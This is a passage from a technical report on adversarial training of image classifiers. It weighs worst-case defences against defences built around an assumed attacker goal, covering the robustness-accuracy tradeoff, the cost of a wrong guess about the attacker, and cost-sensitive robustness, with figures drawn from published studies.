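$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta_u}{d\theta},$$

where the last term describes how the attack adapts to the network. A loop that simply trains on the altered pictures leaves this term out.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) compares training with and without the extra term on small neural networks that face people who want a favourable decision. In an example with data simple enough to plot, the network trained without the term was more robust than an ordinary one, but most of the people who should have been rejected could still game it. The network trained with the term kept its decision boundary further away from them and was much harder to game. It is unknown whether this carries over to ResNet18 and images with thousands of pixels, where the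 term is harder to compute. If it does, the accuracy lost by training against the worst case could be more than the 8 points measured on CIFAR-10, though a label leak would mean that the true loss is smaller.

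## Does the assumed attacker explain the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy?

Assuming a loss-maximising attacker probably isn't the main reason robust image classifiers lose clean accuracy, though it may explain most of the drop in some cases. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' clearest result, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points, while training against one known target per class lowered it by only 2.5. On its own, this suggests that the assumed goal causes about four fifths of the drop. But clean accuracy didn't improve for semantic attackers or on CIFAR-100. Researchers have also attributed the drop to easily altered features, too little training data, and perturbation sets that are too large, none of which depend on what the attacker wants.

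### The tradeoff on current leaderboards

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The leaderboard lists each model's clean accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated the difference between the two for nearly all of the 186 models on the leaderboard.

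| Data set and limit on changes | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy | Mean gap to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

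About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the same network. If we count only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other gaps hardly change. None of the models is newer than 2024.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an adversarial accuracy of 75.3%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% and 45.8%, under a weaker attack. Both figures have risen even though the assumed attacker still wants any error and can still change each pixel value by up to 8. So defenders can recover clean accuracy without changing the assumed attacker's goal. They haven't recovered all of it, since the newer model is much larger and would presumably be more accurate still with ordinary training. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate.

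### Features that are easy to alter

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that ordinary classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but an attacker can easily reverse. They illustrate this with an artificial task in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ other features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

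With 10,000 of these weak features and $\eta=0.03$, each one is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, so that the average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

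Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have the best of both. If the first feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has an adversarial accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack. The attack makes a typical input, whose first feature is right, look just like an unaltered input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, and the typical inputs are 19 times as common. Each point of clean accuracy it gives up can therefore gain at most 19 points of adversarial accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

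With only two labels, the attacker cannot choose which wrong label to cause, but it may still want errors on only one class. Suppose it alters only inputs whose true label is +1, as a spammer alters only spam. The following calculation is original to this report, not a result from the paper. The defender can trust a positive average, because the attacker never alters a −1 input to produce one. It can therefore answer +1 whenever the first feature or the average is positive. This rule is right 94.9% of the time under the attack and 97.4% of the time without it. Changing the attacker's goal recovers about half of the clean accuracy that the robust classifier lost, and robustness barely falls. The fragile features and the attacker's goal are therefore not entirely separate explanations of the tradeoff, because the goal affects which features the defender can safely use.

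### Too little data

The critics argued that resisting errors attackers don't want to cause uses up a model's capacity. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence against this for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network with the same test accuracies as the one trained by Mądry and colleagues classified all of its training pictures correctly, even under attack. So it had enough capacity to fit them, but it did worse than an ordinary network on new pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues think it needed more examples.

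In one constructed problem, robust training can reduce accuracy even though a perfectly robust and accurate solution exists. The model has to predict a number from an input $x$. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the right answer is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. A straight line fits the whole numbers and is easy to learn from few examples. But robust training also requires the same answer slightly to either side of each training input, so the model has to learn a staircase. With 40 training examples, many steps are missing, and the robust model predicts badly there. With 25,000, the examples cover every step, and the robust model does slightly better than the ordinary one because it also handles the rare inputs that aren't whole numbers.

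The extra examples don't need labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels new inputs and the defender then trains the robust model on them as well. In the staircase problem, adding 1,000 unlabelled inputs brought the robust model's error close to the ordinary model's, which mostly removed the tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy shrank as they used more of the training set. They extrapolate that more data would close the gap, but this is less certain than the staircase result.

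Tsipras and colleagues found almost the opposite. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST (handwritten digits), but lowered it when they used the whole training set. When Raghunathan and colleagues ran their own tests on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy at every sample size, though the advantage disappeared as the data grew. They attribute the difference between the two results to the starting values of the network's parameters. So training against a loss-maximising attacker doesn't always lower clean accuracy.

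The defender might also need less data if the attacker's goal is narrower. If no attacker wants dogs mistaken for trucks, the network has fewer conditions to satisfy around each picture of a dog and may be able to learn a simpler rule. In that case, more data and a better description of the attacker could each remove much of the same loss in accuracy.

### Perturbation sets that are too large

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 16 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can turn both into the same picture. Whatever label the classifier gives that picture, at least one of the two attacks succeeds. Robustness and accuracy then conflict no matter how much data the defender has.

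On CIFAR-10, an attacker within the usual limit doesn't seem able to turn a training picture from one class into a training picture from another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 in some pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. On all four data sets they checked, the distance between classes was at least three times the attacker's usual limit, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

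They also prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least twice as far apart as the attacker can move an input. The classifier assigns each altered picture to the class that contains the nearest genuine picture. If the attacker moves a cat by at most $r$, and every dog is at least $2r$ from every cat, the altered picture is still at least as close to the cats as to the dogs. (A picture exactly $r$ from both is a tie, which a slightly larger distance between the classes removes.) The proof doesn't show that anyone can train this classifier, because the defender would have to know every genuine picture of a cat, including those not in its data.

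Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is a fault of current training methods. They say that the artificial task used by Tsipras and colleagues isn't like real images, because its classes overlap and the attacker is allowed changes that are large compared with the distance between them. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Tsipras and colleagues had already conceded that a robust and accurate classifier might exist for real data. They argued that trained networks may still rely on fragile features.

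If poor training is to blame, better training should reduce the loss in accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. Dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 85.2% and left its adversarial accuracy at about 43%. The ordinary network reached 93.8%, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remained. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and adversarial accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%.

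The size of the perturbation set can matter even when the classes are far apart. In Bunzel's comparison, the average gap on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points with the limit of 8 on each pixel value and 3.5 points with a limit of 0.5 on the total change. The total change is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 8 makes a total change of about 1.74. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models, but the attacker's goal can't explain the difference, since the attacker wants any error in both groups.

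### Softer attacks with the same goal

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, also call worst-case training "conservative or even pessimistic". But their solution, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack soon after it succeeds rather than giving the attacker a new goal.

Ordinary adversarial training runs every step of an attack, even if the network misclassifies the image after the second. The later steps can push an image of a cat so far into the region of dogs that, inside the network, altered cats and real dogs become thoroughly mixed and hard to separate. Friendly training stops the attack at the first mistake or up to three steps later, and runs it to the end if the network never makes a mistake. Attacks are therefore weak at first and become stronger as the network improves.

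On CIFAR-10, the friendly method reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit on pixel changes during training, clean accuracy was 87.0% and accuracy under the same test attack rose to 49.9%. They conclude that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy. Their results don't support this, because Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network reached 95.2%, so the friendly method recovered only about a quarter of the clean accuracy lost through standard adversarial training. The tests also predate the wide use of AutoAttack, which may find more errors.

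The 0-1 loss counts any mistake as 1, so an attacker gains nothing by continuing after the first mistake. The friendly attack is thus still a worst-case attack by that measure. It is milder only under cross-entropy, which keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Robey and colleagues, whose attacker also accepts any error, start from the same mismatch between the two losses. In the earlier example with ten labels, it made an attacker who maximises cross-entropy miss an error. The problem gets worse as the number of labels $K$ grows. In general, the attacker's two options are

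$$z_A=\big(\tfrac1K+\epsilon,\ \tfrac1K-\epsilon,\ \tfrac1K,\dots,\tfrac1K\big),\qquad z_B=(0.5-\epsilon,\ 0.5+\epsilon,\ 0,\dots,0),$$

where the first label is the right one and $\epsilon$ is tiny. Only $z_B$ is an error, and its cross-entropy stays near 0.7 however many labels there are. With 1,000 labels, the cross-entropy of $z_A$ is about 6.9, so the attacker chooses the harmless option by a wide margin.

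In this method, the attacker instead maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. An attack succeeds when the margin is positive. The attacker searches separately for each wrong label (nine searches on CIFAR-10) and keeps the change with the largest margin. Each search is a targeted attack, but the attacker has no preferred target. The defender still trains on the cross-entropy loss for the altered picture.

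A network trained this way with ten attack steps had a clean accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 83.7% for standard adversarial training. Both were right about 44% of the time under APGD, a stronger gradient attack. The main advantage came later in training, when standard adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy peaks and then falls. Under a ten-step attack, the standard network's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end, while the accuracy of the network trained on margins fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. When used to measure robustness, the margin attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models.

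Both methods raise clean accuracy by about two points without changing the attacker's goal or reducing measured robustness. Part of the gain from strategic training may also come from easier training rather than from information about which errors matter. An attacker who wants one particular label succeeds less often than one who accepts any wrong label, so fewer of the pictures used to train a network against it fool the network.

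### Zero-sum adversaries in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The worst-case approach trains it alongside an adversary that interferes with the agent's surroundings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them off balance. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, which made the game zero-sum, and the two took turns learning.

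Adversarial training didn't generally make the robots worse when nobody pushed them. The best adversarially trained agent scored about 7% more than the best ordinary one on a running task and 8% more on a walking task. It scored about 1% less on swimming and hopping, and the same on balancing a pole. But Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary could always stop the agent from completing its task. The agent would then have nothing useful to learn, just as no classifier can tell a cat from a dog if the attacker can make them identical.

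Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, address this by changing what the adversary maximises. In their method, RRL-Stack, it chooses an environment $\psi$ to maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[-R]+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi),$$

where $R$ is the agent's total reward and $V^*(\psi)$ is the most that any agent could earn in that environment. Since nobody knows $V^*$, they estimate it by training a second agent in the environments that the adversary produces. With $\alpha=1$ the game is zero-sum. With $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary maximises the agent's regret, which is the best possible reward minus what the agent actually gets. With $\alpha=0$ it ignores the agent and makes the environment as rewarding as possible.

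Suppose the adversary can choose between a blocked road, where every driver scores 0, and a difficult road, where the agent scores 2 and the best driver would score 10. A zero-sum adversary chooses the blocked road, while a regret-maximising adversary chooses the difficult road, which the agent can learn from, because regret is 8 there and 0 on the blocked road.

Something similar happened in their first task, in which a car has to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controls another car's aggressiveness. The zero-sum adversary soon learned to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp and crash. With $\alpha=0.5$, the agent learned to merge and move straight over to the far lane, and it earned more reward than the other agents when Huang and colleagues varied that aggressiveness. This comparison doesn't show how much the adversary's objective mattered,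 because the two agents also used different learning rules. RRL-Stack's rule accounts for how the adversary will respond to each update.

In the second task, which gives a cleaner comparison, the agent lands a simulated spacecraft while the adversary delays its commands by up to ten time steps. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rule with several values of $\alpha$, then tested the agents with fixed delays. Agents trained with 0.4 or 0.5 coped well, those trained with 0 weren't robust, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. The adversary's objective therefore made a difference by itself, although there were only five training runs per setting. But $\alpha$ is a way to keep the training useful, not a description of a real attacker's goal, and it partly makes up for letting the adversary do too much.

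### What share the goal could explain

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's goal could explain anywhere from none to about four fifths of the lost clean accuracy. The high figure comes from random targets that the defender knew in advance. If two of the 10.8 points gained there came from easier training, as the results of Zhang and Robey and colleagues might suggest, the share would fall to about two thirds. A leak of the true label could lower it further. For attackers who want an animal mistaken for a similar animal, the share is close to zero. In the earlier threshold example, the share was negative because the best spam filter for real spammers had lower clean accuracy than the worst-case filter.

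These shares and those of the other explanations needn't add up to 100%. If more data alone would remove most of the loss, and so would assuming a narrower attacker, then each explains most of it. For a defender who knows little about the attacker, though, more data and better training look like safer ways to recover clean accuracy, because they don't require guessing the attacker's goal.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the goal by keeping the perturbation set, data, network and search method fixed. For every training picture, the experimenter would search for the best change towards each wrong label, as Robey and colleagues do. The networks would differ only in which of these changes they train on:

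- the most damaging change, whatever its label
- the change towards a label chosen at random each time the picture comes up
- the change towards a label fixed in advance for each class

The comparison between the last two matters most. Both use attacks with one target, so they should be about equally gentle at the start of training, but only the fixed target lets the network ignore the other errors. If both networks had the same clean accuracy, the gain over worst-case training would come from gentler attacks. If the network with fixed targets did better, knowing the goal would probably be the cause, provided that the fixed targets didn't reveal the true label. The experimenter could check this by swapping the targets of different classes, as described earlier. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of data would show whether the benefit of knowing the goal shrinks as the data grows.

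A single comparison of clean accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a defender can easily trade some robustness for accuracy. When Robey and colleagues increased the number of attack steps in training from 5 to 20 without changing the attacker's goal, clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.1% and accuracy under APGD rose from 41.4% to 45.3%. The experimenter would need to train each kind of network at several attack strengths and compare clean accuracy between networks that do equally well against the same goal-directed attacker.

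## What does a wrong guess about the attacker's goal cost?

A defender who trains for one attacker and meets another may do worse than if it had trained for the worst case. Let $\theta_u$ be the best model for an attacker with utility $u$. If a loss-maximising attacker comes instead, the cost of the wrong guess is

$$W(\theta_u)-W(\theta_w),$$

where $W$ is a model's loss from a loss-maximising attacker and $\theta_w$ is the worst-case model, as before. This cost can't be negative, because no model has a smaller worst-case loss than $\theta_w$. The defender has to weigh it against the cost of the worst-case choice, which is the extra loss from preparing for a loss-maximiser who never comes.

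### The break-even probability

The toy spam filter allows a simple comparison. Against real spammers, the narrower filter (threshold −0.5) has a lower error than the worst-case filter (threshold 0) by 0.0239. Against a loss-maximiser, its error is higher by 0.0290. If $p$ is the probability of a loss-maximiser, the narrower filter has the lower expected error when

$$p<\frac{0.0239}{0.0239+0.0290}\approx 0.45.$$

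So the worst-case filter is the better of the two only if a loss-maximiser is almost as likely as an ordinary spammer.

The defender can also choose a filter other than these two. At $p=0.45$ both have an expected error of 0.121, while a filter with a threshold of −0.25 has an expected error of 0.115. Its error is 0.006 above the best possible against real spammers and 0.007 above it against a loss-maximiser. A defender who is unsure which attacker they face therefore does better to prepare partly for both.

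### The case for caution

This calculation needs a value for $p$, and a defender often has little basis for one. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), one of whom also helped develop strategic training, give a theoretical reason to distrust guesses about attackers. They study people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. The defender knows what these people want but not how much it costs them to change each feature, and it must commit to a single linear classifier.

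Take any two different sets of costs, however close. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that there is a population for which a perfect classifier exists under either set, but every classifier that is perfect under one set is wrong half the time under the other. They build this population around the defender's mistake, so it is an extreme case. For two classes that follow ordinary bell curves, they derive a formula. If each class mean is a distance $m$ from the midpoint, the standard deviation is $\sigma$, and the defender misjudges by $e$ how far people can move, the extra error is

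$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the toy spam filter, $m=2$ and $\sigma=1$. Misjudging the movement by 1 adds 0.057 to the error, and misjudging it by 2 adds 0.227.

A tiny error in estimating what it costs people to change a feature can produce a large error in predicting how far they will change it. Someone who will pay up to 1 for a favourable decision can change a feature by 50 units if each unit costs 0.02, and by 100 units if each costs 0.01. Overestimating the change to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that is too strict rejects suitable people who can't change the feature enough to pass.

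The theorems are about costs, so they support a worst-case assumption about goals only by analogy. When the perturbation set is fixed, a wrong guess about the goal doesn't let the attacker change more pixels. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld minimise the worst-case loss over a set of plausible costs rather than every conceivable one, much as strategic training does with a set of plausible goals.

### Measured costs on image classifiers

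Ehrenberg and colleagues measured their networks' accuracy when the guess about the attacker's goal was right and when the attacker maximised loss instead. The table compares strategically trained ResNet18 networks with adversarially trained ones, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column applies the break-even formula to their results.

| Data set and expected attacker | Gain if the guess is right | Loss if a loss-maximiser comes | Break-even probability |
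|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one known target per class | 8.0 | 15.3 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, wants a label in the same category | 2.9 | 4.8 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, wants a label in another category | 6.0 | 12.1 | 33% |
| Road signs, wants a sign of another type | 6.1 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Road signs, wants a sign of the same type | 9.5 | −7.8 | none |

The network trained against one target per class was right 30.2% of the time under a loss-maximising attack, compared with 45.5% for the adversarially trained network. The wrong guess lowered accuracy least on CIFAR-10 when the defender had trained against confusions within a category. These errors are the easiest to cause, so a loss-maximising attack mostly causes them too.

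The result in the last row should be impossible, since no network can beat the true worst-case model against a loss-maximiser, so the adversarially trained network was evidently not that model. Part of the difference came from the batch size, the number of images in each training update, which was 32 for strategic training and 64 for adversarial training. With 64 for both, the strategically trained network's lead under a loss-maximising attack shrank from 7.8 points to 1.0, which shows that a training setting can affect the result as much as the assumed goal does.

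The break-even probability for single targets may be too high, because a leak of the true label could have inflated the 8.0-point gain. All the figures also assume that every image is attacked. The single-target network was 10.8 points more accurate on clean images, so it does better overall if attackers alter fewer than about 41% of images, even if every attacker maximises loss. If an error on an attacked image is 100 times as harmful as one on a clean image, that limit falls to 0.7%.

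An attacker who knows which errors the defender left out of training can target those errors. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG, an older type of network. When attackers tried to change an image's category, such as getting a dog labelled as a truck, a network trained only against those changes was right 69.8% of the time, 13.0 points more than an adversarially trained network. When attackers aimed for a wrong label within the same category, its accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for the adversarially trained network.

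The opposite mistake did much less harm. A network trained only against confusions within a category was right 48.5% of the time when the attacker wanted to change the category, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. The target that lowered its accuracy most was still one its training had covered.

In theory, knowing the defender's guess makes no difference to a loss-maximising attacker, because it looks for every possible error anyway. The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. The ordinary loss-maximising attack reduced the first of these VGG networks to 25.0% accuracy, and aiming at the undefended labels lowered that by only about one more point.

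### Hedging

To reduce the damage from a wrong guess, Ehrenberg and colleagues train mostly against the expected attacker and sometimes against others. For each batch of images, the defender uses the guessed utility with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a randomly chosen alternative with probability $\epsilon$. (The results in the table already include a little of this, with a random target 10% of the time.)

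The hedge was tested on attackers with one target per class. When the guess was right, the hedged network still beat adversarial training at $\epsilon=0.8$, even for the targets hardest to defend. When the guess was wrong, accuracy against the most damaging single-target attacker rose with $\epsilon$ but stayed below that of adversarial training, even at $\epsilon=1$. At $\epsilon=1$, the defender trains against all targets equally often, whereas adversarial training concentrates on whichever error is easiest to cause.

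The hedge worked better when the defender was wrong about the target but right about its type, such as when the defender expected one change of category and the attacker wanted a different one. In that case, for the targets easiest to defend, the hedged network matched adversarial training at about $\epsilon=0.7$ and then slightly outperformed it.

A different hedge appears in a side experiment, where the attacker wants two labels per class and prefers one of them. During training, if the simulated attacker can't reach either label, it settles for any error. When the preferred label was also the easier one to reach, the results were:

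| Training method | Expected attacker | Loss-maximiser | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted labels only | 63.1% | 30.4% | 73.7% |
| Wanted labels, otherwise any error | 62.1% | 43.2% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial training | 60.8% | 47.9% | 81.7% |

Adding the fallback recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to a wrong guess and lowered accuracy against the expected attacker by only one point. But with the fallback, the network was just 1.3 points better than adversarial training even when the guess was right, so the defender has little to gain from guessing.

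### Adversarial logit pairing

One defence shows how hard it can be to tell a narrow goal from a weak attack. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits, the raw scores a network gives to each label, differ between a picture and its altered version.

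Kannan and colleagues trained and tested against an attacker who wanted one particular wrong label and could change each pixel value by up to 16. They chose targeted attacks because an attacker who accepts any error can succeed by getting one breed of dog mistaken for a very similar one. Earlier researchers had argued that such mistakes mean little and recommended targeted attacks for tests on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks of up to ten steps, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty.

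Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released version of the network with up to 1,000 steps. When the attack aimed for a randomly chosen label, the network's accuracy was 0.6%, and the attack produced that label 98.6% of the time. When the attack aimed for any error, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues responded that their published results came from networks they hadn't released, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may not describe the same model.

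Nearly all of this fall happened while the attacker still wanted a particular label, so the original attacks were too weak. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found the same on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the data set, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. One released network had an accuracy of 31.8% after ten attack steps with random targets. Its accuracy fell to 10.0% after 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% when they also restarted the attack from 100 random points.

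Training against targeted attacks could still have made the network weaker than it needed to be. Engstrom and colleagues criticised this choice as a departure from the min-max objective. They pointed out that a targeted attack is harder for the attacker, so a defence that resists only targeted attacks has passed an easier test. Mosbach and colleagues compared networks trained against any error with networks trained against the least likely label, then attacked both with random targets:

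| Share of altered images in training | Trained against any error | Trained against the least likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| All | 12.5% | 16.3% |

The paper concludes that training against any error is better, but its results support this only when half of the images were altered. When all were altered, the network trained against any error classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly, so it had hardly learned the task. Neither version was trained for the random targets used in the test, so the comparison doesn't show what a correct guess would have achieved.

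A later case separates the attacker's goal from the strength of the attack more clearly. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also used random targets for both training and testing on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues attacked two of the *Feature Denoising* networks with the same limit of 16. Attackers with a random target got the label they wanted on 38% and 40% of images, while attackers who wanted any error left the networks right on only 7.5% and 6.3%. Here, testing against the narrow goal did make the networks look much safer than they were against a loss-maximiser.

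Yet training against any error might not have helped. Qin and colleagues trained their own network without targets, and it was right on 6.1% of images under the same attack and 51.2% of clean images, compared with 64% to 67% of clean images for the networks trained on random targets. They suspect that nobody can defend against changes of up to 16, because the altered images visibly contain parts of other objects. The wrong guess therefore caused almost no measured loss of accuracy, but a defender who tested only with random targets would have badly overestimated the networks' robustness.

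### Attackers who change their goals

A correct guess about the attacker's goal can become wrong after the model is trained. Once attackers learn that the model resists only certain errors, they have a reason to look for ways to profit from the others. Worst-case training gives them less reason to do so because it doesn't deliberately leave any error undefended.

Some attackers have no second choice. A malware author, for example, gains nothing from false alarms, however easy they are to cause. But if a defender trains the camera at the door of a guarded building not to mistake an intruder for the director, the intruder can try to pass as the director's deputy. His goal is still to get in, but the defender left his second choice out of the utility table. The defender can fix this by giving a value of 1 to every label the intruder would accept.

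That doesn't help if the weakness itself attracts a new attacker, such as the shop's rival in the spam example. The experiments with undefended labels show how much damage such a change could do, but not how often it would happen.

Ehrenberg and colleagues reply that adversarial training also depends on a guess, because it protects only against changes within the perturbation set. An attacker may make larger changes or alter the picture in some other way, and one who can switch goals may well be able to switch methods too.

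This is a good reply to anyone who thinks worst-case training makes no assumptions, but it doesn't show that adding another assumption is safe. A defender who guesses both the attacker's method and goal can be wrong about either. Ehrenberg and colleagues themselves accept that adversarial training is safer for a given limit on the attacker's changes.

### Harm, motives and retraining

The break-even probability falls quickly if a loss-maximiser's errors are more harmful than the expected attacker's. If they are ten times as harmful, the probability drops from 45% to 8% for the toy spam filter, and from 34% to 5% for the single-target network on CIFAR-10. This favours worst-case training where the harm can't be undone, as in a car crash, rather than where it can, as when a customer retrieves an invoice from the spam folder.

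Narrower training is easier to justify when the defender can observe what attackers want. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated attacks on CIFAR-10 and then tried to infer their targets. When each class had one target, an ordinary network's wrong answers revealed every target. An adversarially trained network resisted many of the attacks, and its wrong answers revealed the target of only 54.2% of them. Taking the most common wrong answer for each class still recovered 90% of the utility table.

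Comparing the altered pixels with simulated attacks revealed every target, even for the adversarially trained network. But the comparison requires the original picture, and a real attacker may not use the same search method as the simulation. Inferring targets from wrong answers alone was less accurate when attackers had several targets. The recovery rate fell to 76.7% with three per class, because the attacks mostly produced the easy labels and rarely the hard ones. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to what attackers will do once their favourite attack stops working.

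A defender who can retrain quickly can tolerate more wrong guesses. The single-target network's break-even probability of 34% also means that loss-maximisers can be active about a third of the time before adversarial training becomes the better choice. A defender who needs a week to notice a change and retrain can therefore cope with one such week in every three. Training took Ehrenberg and colleagues about two hours, though larger models would take far longer.

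Some defenders can't rely on a second attempt. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld mention financial regulation, where repeated deployment may be too costly or impossible, and environmental conservation, where a single bad round could do great harm. These defenders have to decide which attackers are plausible before seeing how any respond, so they have good reason to prepare for a wide range of goals.

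## Can the defender count only the errors that matter?

Guessing attackers' goals is risky, but a defender usually knows which errors would hurt it. It can therefore count only those errors in the loss and still train against an attacker that maximises the loss, without needing to know what real attackers want. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may count only the malicious programs that pass as harmless.

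### A cost for each confusion

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) weights errors with a cost matrix $C$. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm to the defender when an attacker gets an input of class $j$ labelled as class $k$. In the simplest version, every entry is 1 or 0, and a 0 means the defender doesn't care about that error.

They build on an earlier method that gives guarantees for small networks. For picture $i$ and wrong label $k$, it computes a number $J_{ik}$ that the right label's lead over $k$ can't fall below, whatever allowed change the attacker makes. If $J_{ik}$ is positive, no allowed change can produce the label $k$. The training objective is

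$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_i L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\alpha\sum_j\frac1{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k:\,C_{jk}>0}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{ik}}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures and $N_j$ the number in class $j$. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, where every error counts. The second is a penalty that grows as the attacker gets closer to a costly label. Confusions with a cost of 0 don't appear in it at all. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much clean accuracy the defender will give up for robustness.

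The table compares networks trained this way with networks trained to resist all confusions equally. The certified error is the share of pictures in the relevant classes for which the method can't rule out a costly confusion, so it is an upper limit on the attacker's success rate. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to a fifth of its range on MNIST and 2/255 of its range on CIFAR-10.

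| Costly confusions | Certified error, uniform training | Certified error, cost-sensitive training | Clean error, uniform training | Clean error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, a 4 read as a 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, ten random confusions | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| MNIST, any error on an even digit | 13.1% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, a frog read as a bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
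| CIFAR-10, any error on a dog | 57.2% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10, an animal read as a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% | 26.7% |

On MNIST, cost-sensitive training removed about 90% of the certified error when only one kind of confusion was costly, and less than 30% when half of all kinds were. Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs. In a test loosely based on a cheque forger, turning a digit into a larger one costs the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 and reading it as a 2 costs 1. Training with these costs lowered the average certified cost from 2.245 to 0.947.

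Some of the improvement may not come from the cost matrix. Zhang and Evans trained the comparison networks on a worst-case loss alone, without the separate term for unaltered pictures, and that term could explain part of the lower clean error. A fairer comparison would use the same formula with a cost of 1 for every confusion. Zhang and Evans also chose $\alpha$ to get the lowest certified error while keeping clean error below 4% on MNIST and 35% on CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't show how accurate a cost-sensitive network could be.

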